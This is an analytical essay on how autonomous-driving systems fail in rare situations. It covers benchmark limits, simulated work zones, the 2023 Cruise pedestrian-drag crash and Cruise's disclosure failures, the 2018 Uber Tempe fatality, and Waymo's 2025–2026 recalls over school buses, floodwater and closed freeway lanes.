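*Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the CARLA simulator to compare a car that had only a small onboard model with cars that could also consult a larger reasoning model over the network. Each set-up made 40 runs, ten of them past a roadwork closure. The cars with the larger model passed all ten closures, and the car without it passed none. Much of this apparent benefit comes from the test's design, because passing a closure required a lane change and the onboard system could only tell the car to proceed, slow down or stop. In a separate test over a normal network connection, where the closure came into view late, the cars with the larger model passed 17 and 18 of 20.

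WOD-E2E is also a weaker test of unfamiliar situations than its focus on rare scenes suggests, because the same search found both its training clips and its test clips. The test scenes are rare on the road, but a model trained on the training clips has already seen the main kinds. Even so, training on these clips raised a basic model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22 on a similar internal test, about as much as giving it extra cameras. The hand-picked Spotlight scenes are probably closer to real surprises. The smaller version of DriveMA scored 7.25 on them, compared with 8.06 overall.

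### Work zones and new cities

A harder test is to give models scenes of a kind largely missing from their training. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from dashcam videos of American work zones, chosen because commercial self-driving cars still have trouble with them. The software reconstructs each scene in three dimensions, using Google Street View images to fix its scale and position, and places it on an independent map. The resulting dataset, ROADWork4D, has 4,244 scenes from 17 cities.

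Ghosh and colleagues checked each reconstruction by replaying the human driver's route in the simulator. The driver had got through without incident, so a low score pointed to an error in the reconstruction or the map. They kept the 2,201 scenes in which the human route scored above 90 out of 100 and used them to test planners trained on a million scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of ordinary driving. The simulator gave each planner the position of every object, so the failures come from planning rather than poor vision.

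| Planner | How it chooses a path | Score | Scenes with a collision | Score if every mapped lane counts as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 30.9 |
| Pluto, learned version | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 43.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 53.0 | 2.2% | 57.4 |
| Pluto, hybrid version | Learned, with a rule-based safety check | 57.5 | 4.7% | 68.8 |

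Hand-written rules beat every purely learned planner by at least 20 points, which counts against the view that learning handles rare cases better. But the rules also did poorly. In a work zone, the open route may cross a painted line or use a lane that the map assigns to something else, and planners that follow the centre of mapped lanes miss it. The hybrid planner left the permitted area in 17.8% of scenes, but in only 1.2% when every mapped lane counted as open. A weakness of the strict score is that it treats the human driver's lanes as the only acceptable route.

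This is the strongest laboratory evidence that ordinary driving data doesn't prepare a planner for unusual scenes. None of the planners was a vision-language-action model, so the result doesn't show that larger models would fail in the same way. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that learned planners need training data with better coverage of work zones. If they are right, the result fits the view that rare failures only delay trustworthy autonomy, at least for work zones, which are common enough to film in 17 cities. It gives less reason for optimism about types of situations that hardly anyone has filmed.

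The most direct test of generalisation would be to train a model in some cities and measure how much worse it drives in others. WOD-E2E could support this, because several of its cities appear only in the test clips. But Waymo ranks entries by their average over the 11 scenario types, which mixes familiar and new cities, so the ranking doesn't show how much performance drops in new ones. Compared with nuPlan, which covers only four cities and ordinary roads, ROADWork4D changes both the cities and the type of road. Ghosh and colleagues found that the layout of the work zones was the main difficulty, which suggests that the change of city mattered less. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of weather. Alpamayo's success on Waymo's clips is encouraging because it shows that a model can cope with a new vehicle and new cameras, but a new camera is a much more predictable change than a new kind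 of street.

### Simulated rare events

Rare scenes are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, so developers also generate them with world models. These are networks that have learned from recordings how scenes unfold and can produce new ones, such as Waymo's example of a wrong-way vehicle. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect generated scenes to help most with abrupt cut-ins, odd construction layouts, unusual pedestrians and disputes over right of way.

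Koopman's objection that a simulator tests only what someone has thought of applies most to scenes that people write by hand. Hodge and colleagues instead use language models small enough to run on a laptop. One model writes a scenario based on the system's requirements and a description of where it will operate, and a second model criticises it. A simulator runs the improved version, and the results guide the next round towards either variations on a failure or something new. Hodge and colleagues report that this finds more edge cases and hazards than the older methods of generating scenarios they compared it with.

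The objection then becomes that simulated scenes are limited by what the models have learned. A language model can put a sofa on a slip road that no fleet has driven, and it may be good at generating the unfamiliar combinations of familiar things that worry Koopman. But it works from a written description of the operating conditions, which Hodge and colleagues acknowledge may not capture every possible scenario. The behaviour of simulated people is also limited by the recordings. In Waymo's scaling study they either repeated what someone had done in a recording or imitated recorded behaviour, so such a pedestrian is unlikely to do anything very different from what recorded pedestrians did.

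Ghosh and colleagues avoid part of the problem by starting from real footage rather than imagined scenes. But their method keeps only scenes that a driver passed without incident and that the software could reconstruct well enough for the human route to score highly. Nearly half of the 4,244 scenes failed that check, and some of those may have been unusual in ways that matter.

Generated scenes are also better for finding failures than for showing that few remain, because simulation doesn't measure how often those scenes occur on real roads. If a car hits a simulated cyclist in one scene out of a thousand, engineers have found a fault to fix, but they can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how common such scenes are, and they can only learn that from real driving.

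### What an average score shows about a failure every million miles

A test average is useful for ranking models and for showing whether they improve as they grow. A low average can also expose a weakness, as it did in the work zones. But the same average can result from very different behaviour. If a rating of 10 were available in every WOD-E2E scene, a model could average 8.1 by scoring 8.1 every time, or by scoring 10 in 68% of scenes and the minimum of 4 in the other 32%. The minimum also hides how severe a failure is, because a path that clips a kerb and one that kills a pedestrian can both be rated 4. Hodge and colleagues make the general point that averages over fixed datasets conceal failures confined to a few conditions.

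Small differences at the top of the ranking are weak evidence about safety. Raising the score on one of the 1,505 test clips from the minimum to perfect increases the average by about 0.004. The 0.025 gap between Seo and Joa's result and that of Sun and colleagues is therefore equivalent to about six such improvements. A new version of a model could gain that much overall while failing in several scenes that the old one handled.

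The test is also too small to contain many failures of the kind that matters most. WOD-E2E holds about 12 hours of the kinds of scenes that make up less than 0.03% of driving. If these were a fair sample of the tail, they would be the unusual part of roughly 40,000 hours of driving, or around 500,000 miles at the average speed of about 12.5 miles per hour in Waymo's scaling data. A type of failure that happens once in a million miles would have at best about a 40% chance of appearing anywhere in the dataset, and a lower chance of appearing in the test clips.

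Concentrating on rare scenes still makes testing far more efficient. By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning about deaths, a car must drive about three million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once per million miles. If every failure fell within the rarest 0.03% of driving, 900 miles of those scenes would be enough. The WOD-E2E test clips cover perhaps 60 miles, so a 900-mile benchmark is feasible.

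But the saving depends on the search finding every kind of scene in which the car might fail. Engineers write the search rules before they know where the failures are, and the test misses mistakes in scenes that look ordinary. For example, Waymo's published rules for WOD-E2E list emergency vehicles but not school buses.

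## Crash investigations, above all the Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash investigation can show the order in which things went wrong, which a test average can't. Probably the best-documented robotaxi crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed two reports on it with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. In one, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what the company knew and what it told officials, using more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff. In the other, the engineering consultancy Exponent worked out what the car's software did.

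Cruise commissioned both the Quinn Emanuel report and Exponent's analysis. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, and Cruise blacked out many passages of Exponent's analysis as confidential. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that Cruise concealed even the number of cameras on the car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines of the two reports and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible. The facts in them that count against Cruise are therefore the easiest to believe.

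### The collision

The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars started across the intersection. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

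The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
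| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The car had been tracking her, correctly labelled as a pedestrian, for more than 30 seconds before the Nissan hit her. From 4.8 seconds before the car itself hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a crash between them. But its planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the car's own path, not whether they might hit each other. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the car began to lose track of her. It eventually braked because it detected that something occupied the space ahead, but it had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it reached her.

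Cruise wrote in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable". It estimated that a driver typically needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed just over a second to stop. The Nissan's impact gave 2.9 seconds' warning, so an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too.

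The case for the Cruise car is weaker. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided the pedestrian completely by commanding braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman rightly takes this as proof that stopping was physically possible, but a car reacting only to her landing would have had no time to notice her. The better objection is that the car had 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and that deadline. If it had treated a person struck in the next lane as an emergency, it could have braked at any point in that interval and stopped in time. Exponent suggests that even this reaction might not have been enough, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

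Koopman also criticises how the car approached the crosswalk. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed. She might also have seen the Nissan and run back. An ordinary driver already travelling at that speed probably could not have avoided the collision, but a machine whose makers promise faster reactions than a person's probably could have.

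### The drag

When a Cruise car detected a collision, its software estimated how serious the impact was and which side of the car was hit, then chose how to stop. It located the impact using the positions of objects it had tracked just before. Just before this collision, the woman was so low and so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

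Because of that mistake, the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying put, as it would have after a frontal collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was wrong on its map, so the software calculated that it still had some way to go. With a correct map, the car would not have needed to move. Exponent calls the misjudged side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

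The unreliable pedestrian label made no difference at this stage because, after a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. Under its own rules, the car might have hit someone, but it drove off without knowing the pedestrian's position.

There were other signs that a person was underneath the car, but its software never recognised this. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them. A wheel lost traction because she was resisting the car's motion. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software interpreted as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block.

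Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. After the collision, unlike during it, the car did much worse than a person would have. The pullover was itself a safety procedure, meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a crash until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be under it.

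### What the remote staff knew

Cruise's remote assistants, who worked in Arizona, connected to the car within about five seconds of the collision, while it was already pulling over. Notes from Cruise's internal review record that one assistant saw the woman "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps", and that another saw the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either assistant, and the first assistant's account is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding that the woman had landed face down on the road.

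The car set off again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so nobody could have intervened before it moved. Cruise later told regulators that its remote staff were connected when the car moved, that the car had decided to move by itself, and that the staff gave their first input after the final stop. Cruise's cars regularly relied on remote help in ordinary driving, but this time the software didn't wait for it. Koopman thinks a brief wait would be worthwhile after any collision, even if it holds up traffic.

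The staff's failures came afterwards. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, but a bystander called them two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they spoke to the remote staff through the car and asked them to keep it still. Cruise's incident team rated the crash minor at 9:49 p.m. and didn't rate it major until 11:31 p.m. The first company-wide message about the drag came at 3:45 a.m., from an engineer who had worked it out from the remote assistance data. Cruise's reviewers didn't interview the remote staff until more than a week after the crash.

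### Sorting the failure by cause

The collision mostly fits the cause people tend to think of first, which is that the car met an unfamiliar situation. The car could track a pedestrian on foot and a Nissan in the next lane, but it could not track a person the Nissan had thrown into the air. It is less clear that the situation was beyond the car's understanding, because the software had already predicted intersecting paths but gave that prediction no weight.

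The software detected that the car had hit something that might be a person, but the car still dragged the pedestrian because its designers had prioritized clearing the lane after a side impact. Recording millions more miles of ordinary driving would not have changed that choice. Better sensing around the car's body would have helped, and so would a rule to stay stopped whenever the object might be a person.

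There is no evidence of a regression. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. Technicians had recalibrated a camera that morning, but their tests confirmed that it was working. The system worked more or less as designed, but the design was inadequate, which engineers call a functional insufficiency, the type of hazard that the ISO 21448 standard covers. Human helpers didn't cause the drag, because the car never sent them a request for guidance.

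The map error was an ordinary mistake in stored data and doesn't fit any of the four causes. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable and that the rest of the system therefore has to tolerate them.

On 2 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 driving systems, with a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary. If rare failures only delay trustworthy autonomy, engineers should be able to correct a problem soon after they find it, and Cruise issued this correction within a month. But the recall listed only the unwanted pullover as the defect. The car also failed to react when the Nissan hit someone a few feet away, which is probably harder to fix.

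### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Cruise's staff thought that no reasonable design team would have planned for this sequence. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, reportedly called it an "edge case". Cruise prepared an answer for NHTSA saying that nobody could reasonably expect the Nissan to speed up, hit the pedestrian, and send her over the car into the next lane. After officials at the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked about anticipating such a crash, staff privately called the question an "insane hypothetical".

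Koopman replies that the crash happened anyway, and that developers' impressions of what is reasonable shouldn't replace a methodical safety analysis. A robotaxi will meet many situations that someone else caused, and it needs to respond sensibly to nearly all of them.

Who is right depends on how narrowly one describes the event. A pedestrian thrown into the lane by a neighbouring car is extremely rare, and a list of event types detailed enough to include her case would be enormous. A person lying against or under the car after a collision is a much broader type, which can result whenever a car hits a pedestrian. The designers could have written a rule for that without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash. Their defence is therefore fairly good for the collision but poor for the dragging.

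Pausing to let a person look at the camera feeds would have caused little disruption compared with the risk of moving. Still, a car that stops in a traffic lane after every light knock causes problems of its own. The city had complained repeatedly about Cruise cars blocking streets and getting in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this criticism may have encouraged the design.

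On 3 October, engineers asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until they had a quick fix for detecting people under or near a car. Vogt and the chief operating officer, who knew about the drag by then, decided that the data didn't justify it, given the fleet's overall record. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road in California for three more weeks. An event can be too rare to plan for and still reveal a flaw that every car in the fleet shares.

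Koopman concludes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. He argues that a safety driver could have kept the car from dragging the pedestrian and might have braked before the collision. An earlier death shows how much this depends on what the safety driver is doing.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a dark road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the system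 recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, a feature meant to prevent needless hard braking delayed braking for a second. The car hit her at about 39 mph. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors.

The Uber crash in Tempe happened in a common situation, a pedestrian crossing a road away from a crosswalk. But Uber's system and Cruise's shared a weakness, because both lost the history of a person they had been tracking. Uber's lost it when it changed the pedestrian's label, and Cruise's when it lost sight of the pedestrian in the tumble. Tempe also weakens the argument for safety drivers, since a person with nothing to do for hours may stop watching. In San Francisco, though, even a distracted driver would probably have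 felt the car run over something and braked.

### What brought Cruise down

Before Cruise's staff briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 employees had learned that the car had dragged the woman. In the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, an engineer played or tried to play a 45-second video over a poor home internet connection. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the drag, because they planned to answer questions but otherwise rely on the video. When the video played properly that afternoon for the city's transport, police and fire officials, they asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it.

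DMV officials maintain that they never saw that part of the video. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the drag, and only the third, a month after the crash, included it. Cruise also told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and kept saying so for hours after senior staff knew it was wrong.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, which would have made little sense if the company were trying to hide the dragging. Smith thinks the worst conduct was towards the public, and that at some point it became intentional. The internal messages support him, because they show that Cruise's leaders discussed correcting their public statement after they learned of the dragging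 and decided not to. The later criminal case also went further than Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's conduct towards regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere. Vogt left, as did 11 employees involved in the briefings, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 over the incomplete crash reports. GM had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi service when it stopped funding it in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

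Koopman argues that the service had to shut down mainly because Cruise failed to disclose the drag, rather than because of the crash itself. This seems right for the suspension, but the DMV's order also found that the cars were not safe for public operation, and the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet that August after a crash with a fire engine. A completely honest Cruise would still have needed a recall, and perhaps a pause, but it would have had a much better chance of coming back quickly. GM's decision came more than a year later and was about money.

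This makes Cruise's closure weak evidence that rare failures cap autonomy. Engineers could correct the pullover, and a better driving system would only partly have removed the reasons the company closed. The closure also shows that a service can lose its permission to operate long before it has driven enough miles for anyone to judge its safety.

### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as any part of the child was visible, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that the car stayed still, then moved to the side of the road and waited until the police released it, and that the company called 911 and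 notified NHTSA the same day. This is close to the sequence Koopman wanted from Cruise, and Waymo's service continued.

NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. NHTSA asked whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo argued that, according to its model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But that comparison assumes the human was already driving at the car's speed, and a careful driver might have been going slower. Braking equally hard over the same distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by about 253, which is the square of 15.9. If the child had appeared at the same distance, a car travelling at just under 16 mph and braking equally hard would therefore have stopped in time.

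The calculation is rough and relies on Waymo's own figures, but it shifts the question from the car's reaction time, which was good, to whether the car understood what a school at drop-off time implies. Ullrich and colleagues use almost the same scene as an example of a car that sees everything and still drives too fast.

### From one crash to a rate

These investigations are good for explaining how a failure happened, and engineers at other companies can check their own systems for the same faults. The investigations are less useful for estimating how often such failures occur.

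Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, one in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from an alarming one per 0.9 million miles to an excellent one per 200 million or so. The crash drew attention partly because it was so severe. If the software had mistaken a frontal knock for a side impact and pulled over with nobody underneath, there would probably have been no public investigation. NHTSA's investigation that October also covered three other events involving pedestrians.

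In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that had driven 200 million miles, as Waymo's now has, would have had between two and 20 such collisions. A company could narrow that range by searching its logs for every collision that its software placed on the wrong side of the car, including those that hurt nobody.

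## Recall filings: school buses, floodwater and closed freeway lanes

Cruise's recall followed a single crash. Waymo filed at least six recalls with NHTSA between May 2025 and November 2026, several for failures that recurred after the company had acted to stop them. A crash investigation can explain one failure in detail, but a series of filings can also show whether a repair lasted.

### What a filing contains

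An American company that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA what the defect is, how many units may have it and how the company will fix it. Robotaxis rarely go back to a garage for a recall. Waymo owns all its cars and updates their software itself, so it has sometimes finished the repair before filing the recall.

Waymo fixed its software's problem with gates and chains before it issued a recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven collisions between Waymo's cars and chains or gates since December 2022. Waymo then reported nine more. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone. Waymo was already working on the problem, released improved software on 7 November 2024, and had updated all 1,212 affected driving systems by 26 December. It decided to conduct the recall on 1 May 2025 "to fulfill relevant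 regulatory reporting obligations". The date of a recall is therefore a poor guide to when the cars had the defect.

Waymo writes these reports, so it decides how to describe the cause and which events to count. It attributes the crashes into gates and chains to how the cars detected or responded to the barriers, which is vague because it covers most of what a self-driving car does. The later filings are more specific. Waymo reports the defect in 100% of units each time because the defect is in software that the cars share. A bad batch of brake parts, by contrast, might affect only a few cars out of a hundred.

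### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car in Georgia. According to NHTSA, the car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, passed in front of it, then turned and drove along its whole left side, past the stop arm. Children were getting off nearby. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been other incidents.

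In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release. Its software is designed to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the behaviour before the release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to get out of its way.

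This is a clear regression. The rules about stopping for a school bus and not blocking one had worked together until engineers changed a third part of the system. Ullrich and colleagues' warning about modules that depend on one another applies here, because testing the new prediction method alone could have shown an improvement.

Waymo's first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. The company's own monitoring detected it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and the update reached all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall after reviewing data on how often human drivers illegally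 pass school buses. The filing doesn't include that data. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

The Austin school district counted more violations, listing 19 in a letter to Waymo. In one, Michigan Public (2025) reported, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the 19 may have had other causes, or may never have led to a citation that Waymo linked to the fault. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether the company would stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested, and whether it had fixed the software. Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix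 illegal school bus passing* (2025).

School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, quotes the district as saying that five of the 19 violations came after a reassuring letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, because the rollout took until 17 November. The rollout can't explain the incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating. The second involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. A remote worker's error also contributed to one school-bus incident, so correcting the car's software alone would not have prevented it.

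On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported that the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true. The query is also meant to find out what caused the later incidents. The November correction failed if the cars were still moving off to avoid blocking the bus, but it may have fixed the fault it was written for if they were passing buses for some other reason.

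### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to drive through, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a defect that may cause a car to slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

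The car had already detected the water, so better detection would not have fixed this. Depth is harder to judge because shallow and deep water can look alike from a distance, and human drivers get it wrong too. The car's response to that uncertainty is what matters. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could proceed cautiously when they should have stopped.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. In its filing of 6 May, Waymo called these limits an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one.

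NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in a letter titled *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The letter marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. No amended report appears to be public, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars can now handle flooded roads themselves or still depend on the company to keep them away.

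The interim limits may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. To keep its cars out of floodwater, the company has to know where the water will be or close a much larger area.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, then in Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. Within six months of the November launch, its cars had begun driving into roadworks.

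| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned work zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven entries into closed lanes in the Bay Area, between the cones | Restricted freeway driving again, filed a recall and updated the software |
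| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Changed its limits on 6 November to reduce exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three entries into lanes closed with cones | Added limits, then halted freeway rides in every market |

The entries in April and May had different causes. In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise the signs that closed the ramps. Waymo could reduce that risk with better information about closures that road agencies plan in advance. In the Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the work zone, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that during a ride in San Francisco that May, his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it.

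The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a driver. The filing NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms, but the amended version of 2 July is more detailed. The new software was better at recognising freeway work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a work zone.

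The filing and the press give different dates for the cars' return to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the new software. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, and Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, also dates it to late July. Driving without paying passengers most likely resumed first, but neither the filing nor the articles confirm this. The one-month difference makes it harder to estimate how far the cars drove with the new software.

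On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

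On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for service and testing. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Its service on city streets continued.

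Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, on 19 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the filing as listing eight entries up to 6 November and three on 9 November, which confirms the widely reported total of 11. Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Unlike the June recall, this one includes the sixth generation of the driving system. Waymo said the entries had caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November 2026, it was still working on a final remedy, and its interim remedy was to stay off freeways.

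The autumn failures resembled those that the June software was meant to prevent. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on the November filings, reports that the cars failed to properly recognise lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, and could then continue at high speed. Since June, a car that detected a possible work zone should have slowed down, but this change had no effect if the car didn't detect one.

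Work zones are difficult partly because they change the road faster than anyone updates the map. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) mentions displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures, all of which a car has to interpret in context. The planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested in simulated work zones did poorly too.

### An officer the car could no longer see

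On 19 November, Waymo filed a separate recall, 26E087, over how its cars respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo identified no other collision with this cause. It began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

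The software read the signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. The Uber car in Tempe and the Cruise car in San Francisco had a related weakness, since each lost the history of a pedestrian it had been tracking. In all three cases, the car had useful information about a person but was no longer using it when it was needed a few seconds later. The situations look very different from outside, which suggests that a list of unusual scenes is a poor guide to which failures are related.

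### How few of the situations were new

The table applies the four causes of failure to each case.

| Failure | What went wrong | Most likely cause | How unusual the situation was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, 2022 to 2024 | Detection or response | Can't be determined from the filing | Ordinary |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A new prediction method made cars move off so as not to block the bus | Regression, which led to a wrong priority | Ordinary |
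| School buses after the correction | Still under investigation | Unknown, with a human helper's mistake in one case | Ordinary |
| Floodwater, April 2026 | The car detected the water, slowed and drove on | Wrong priority | Occasional, and well known |
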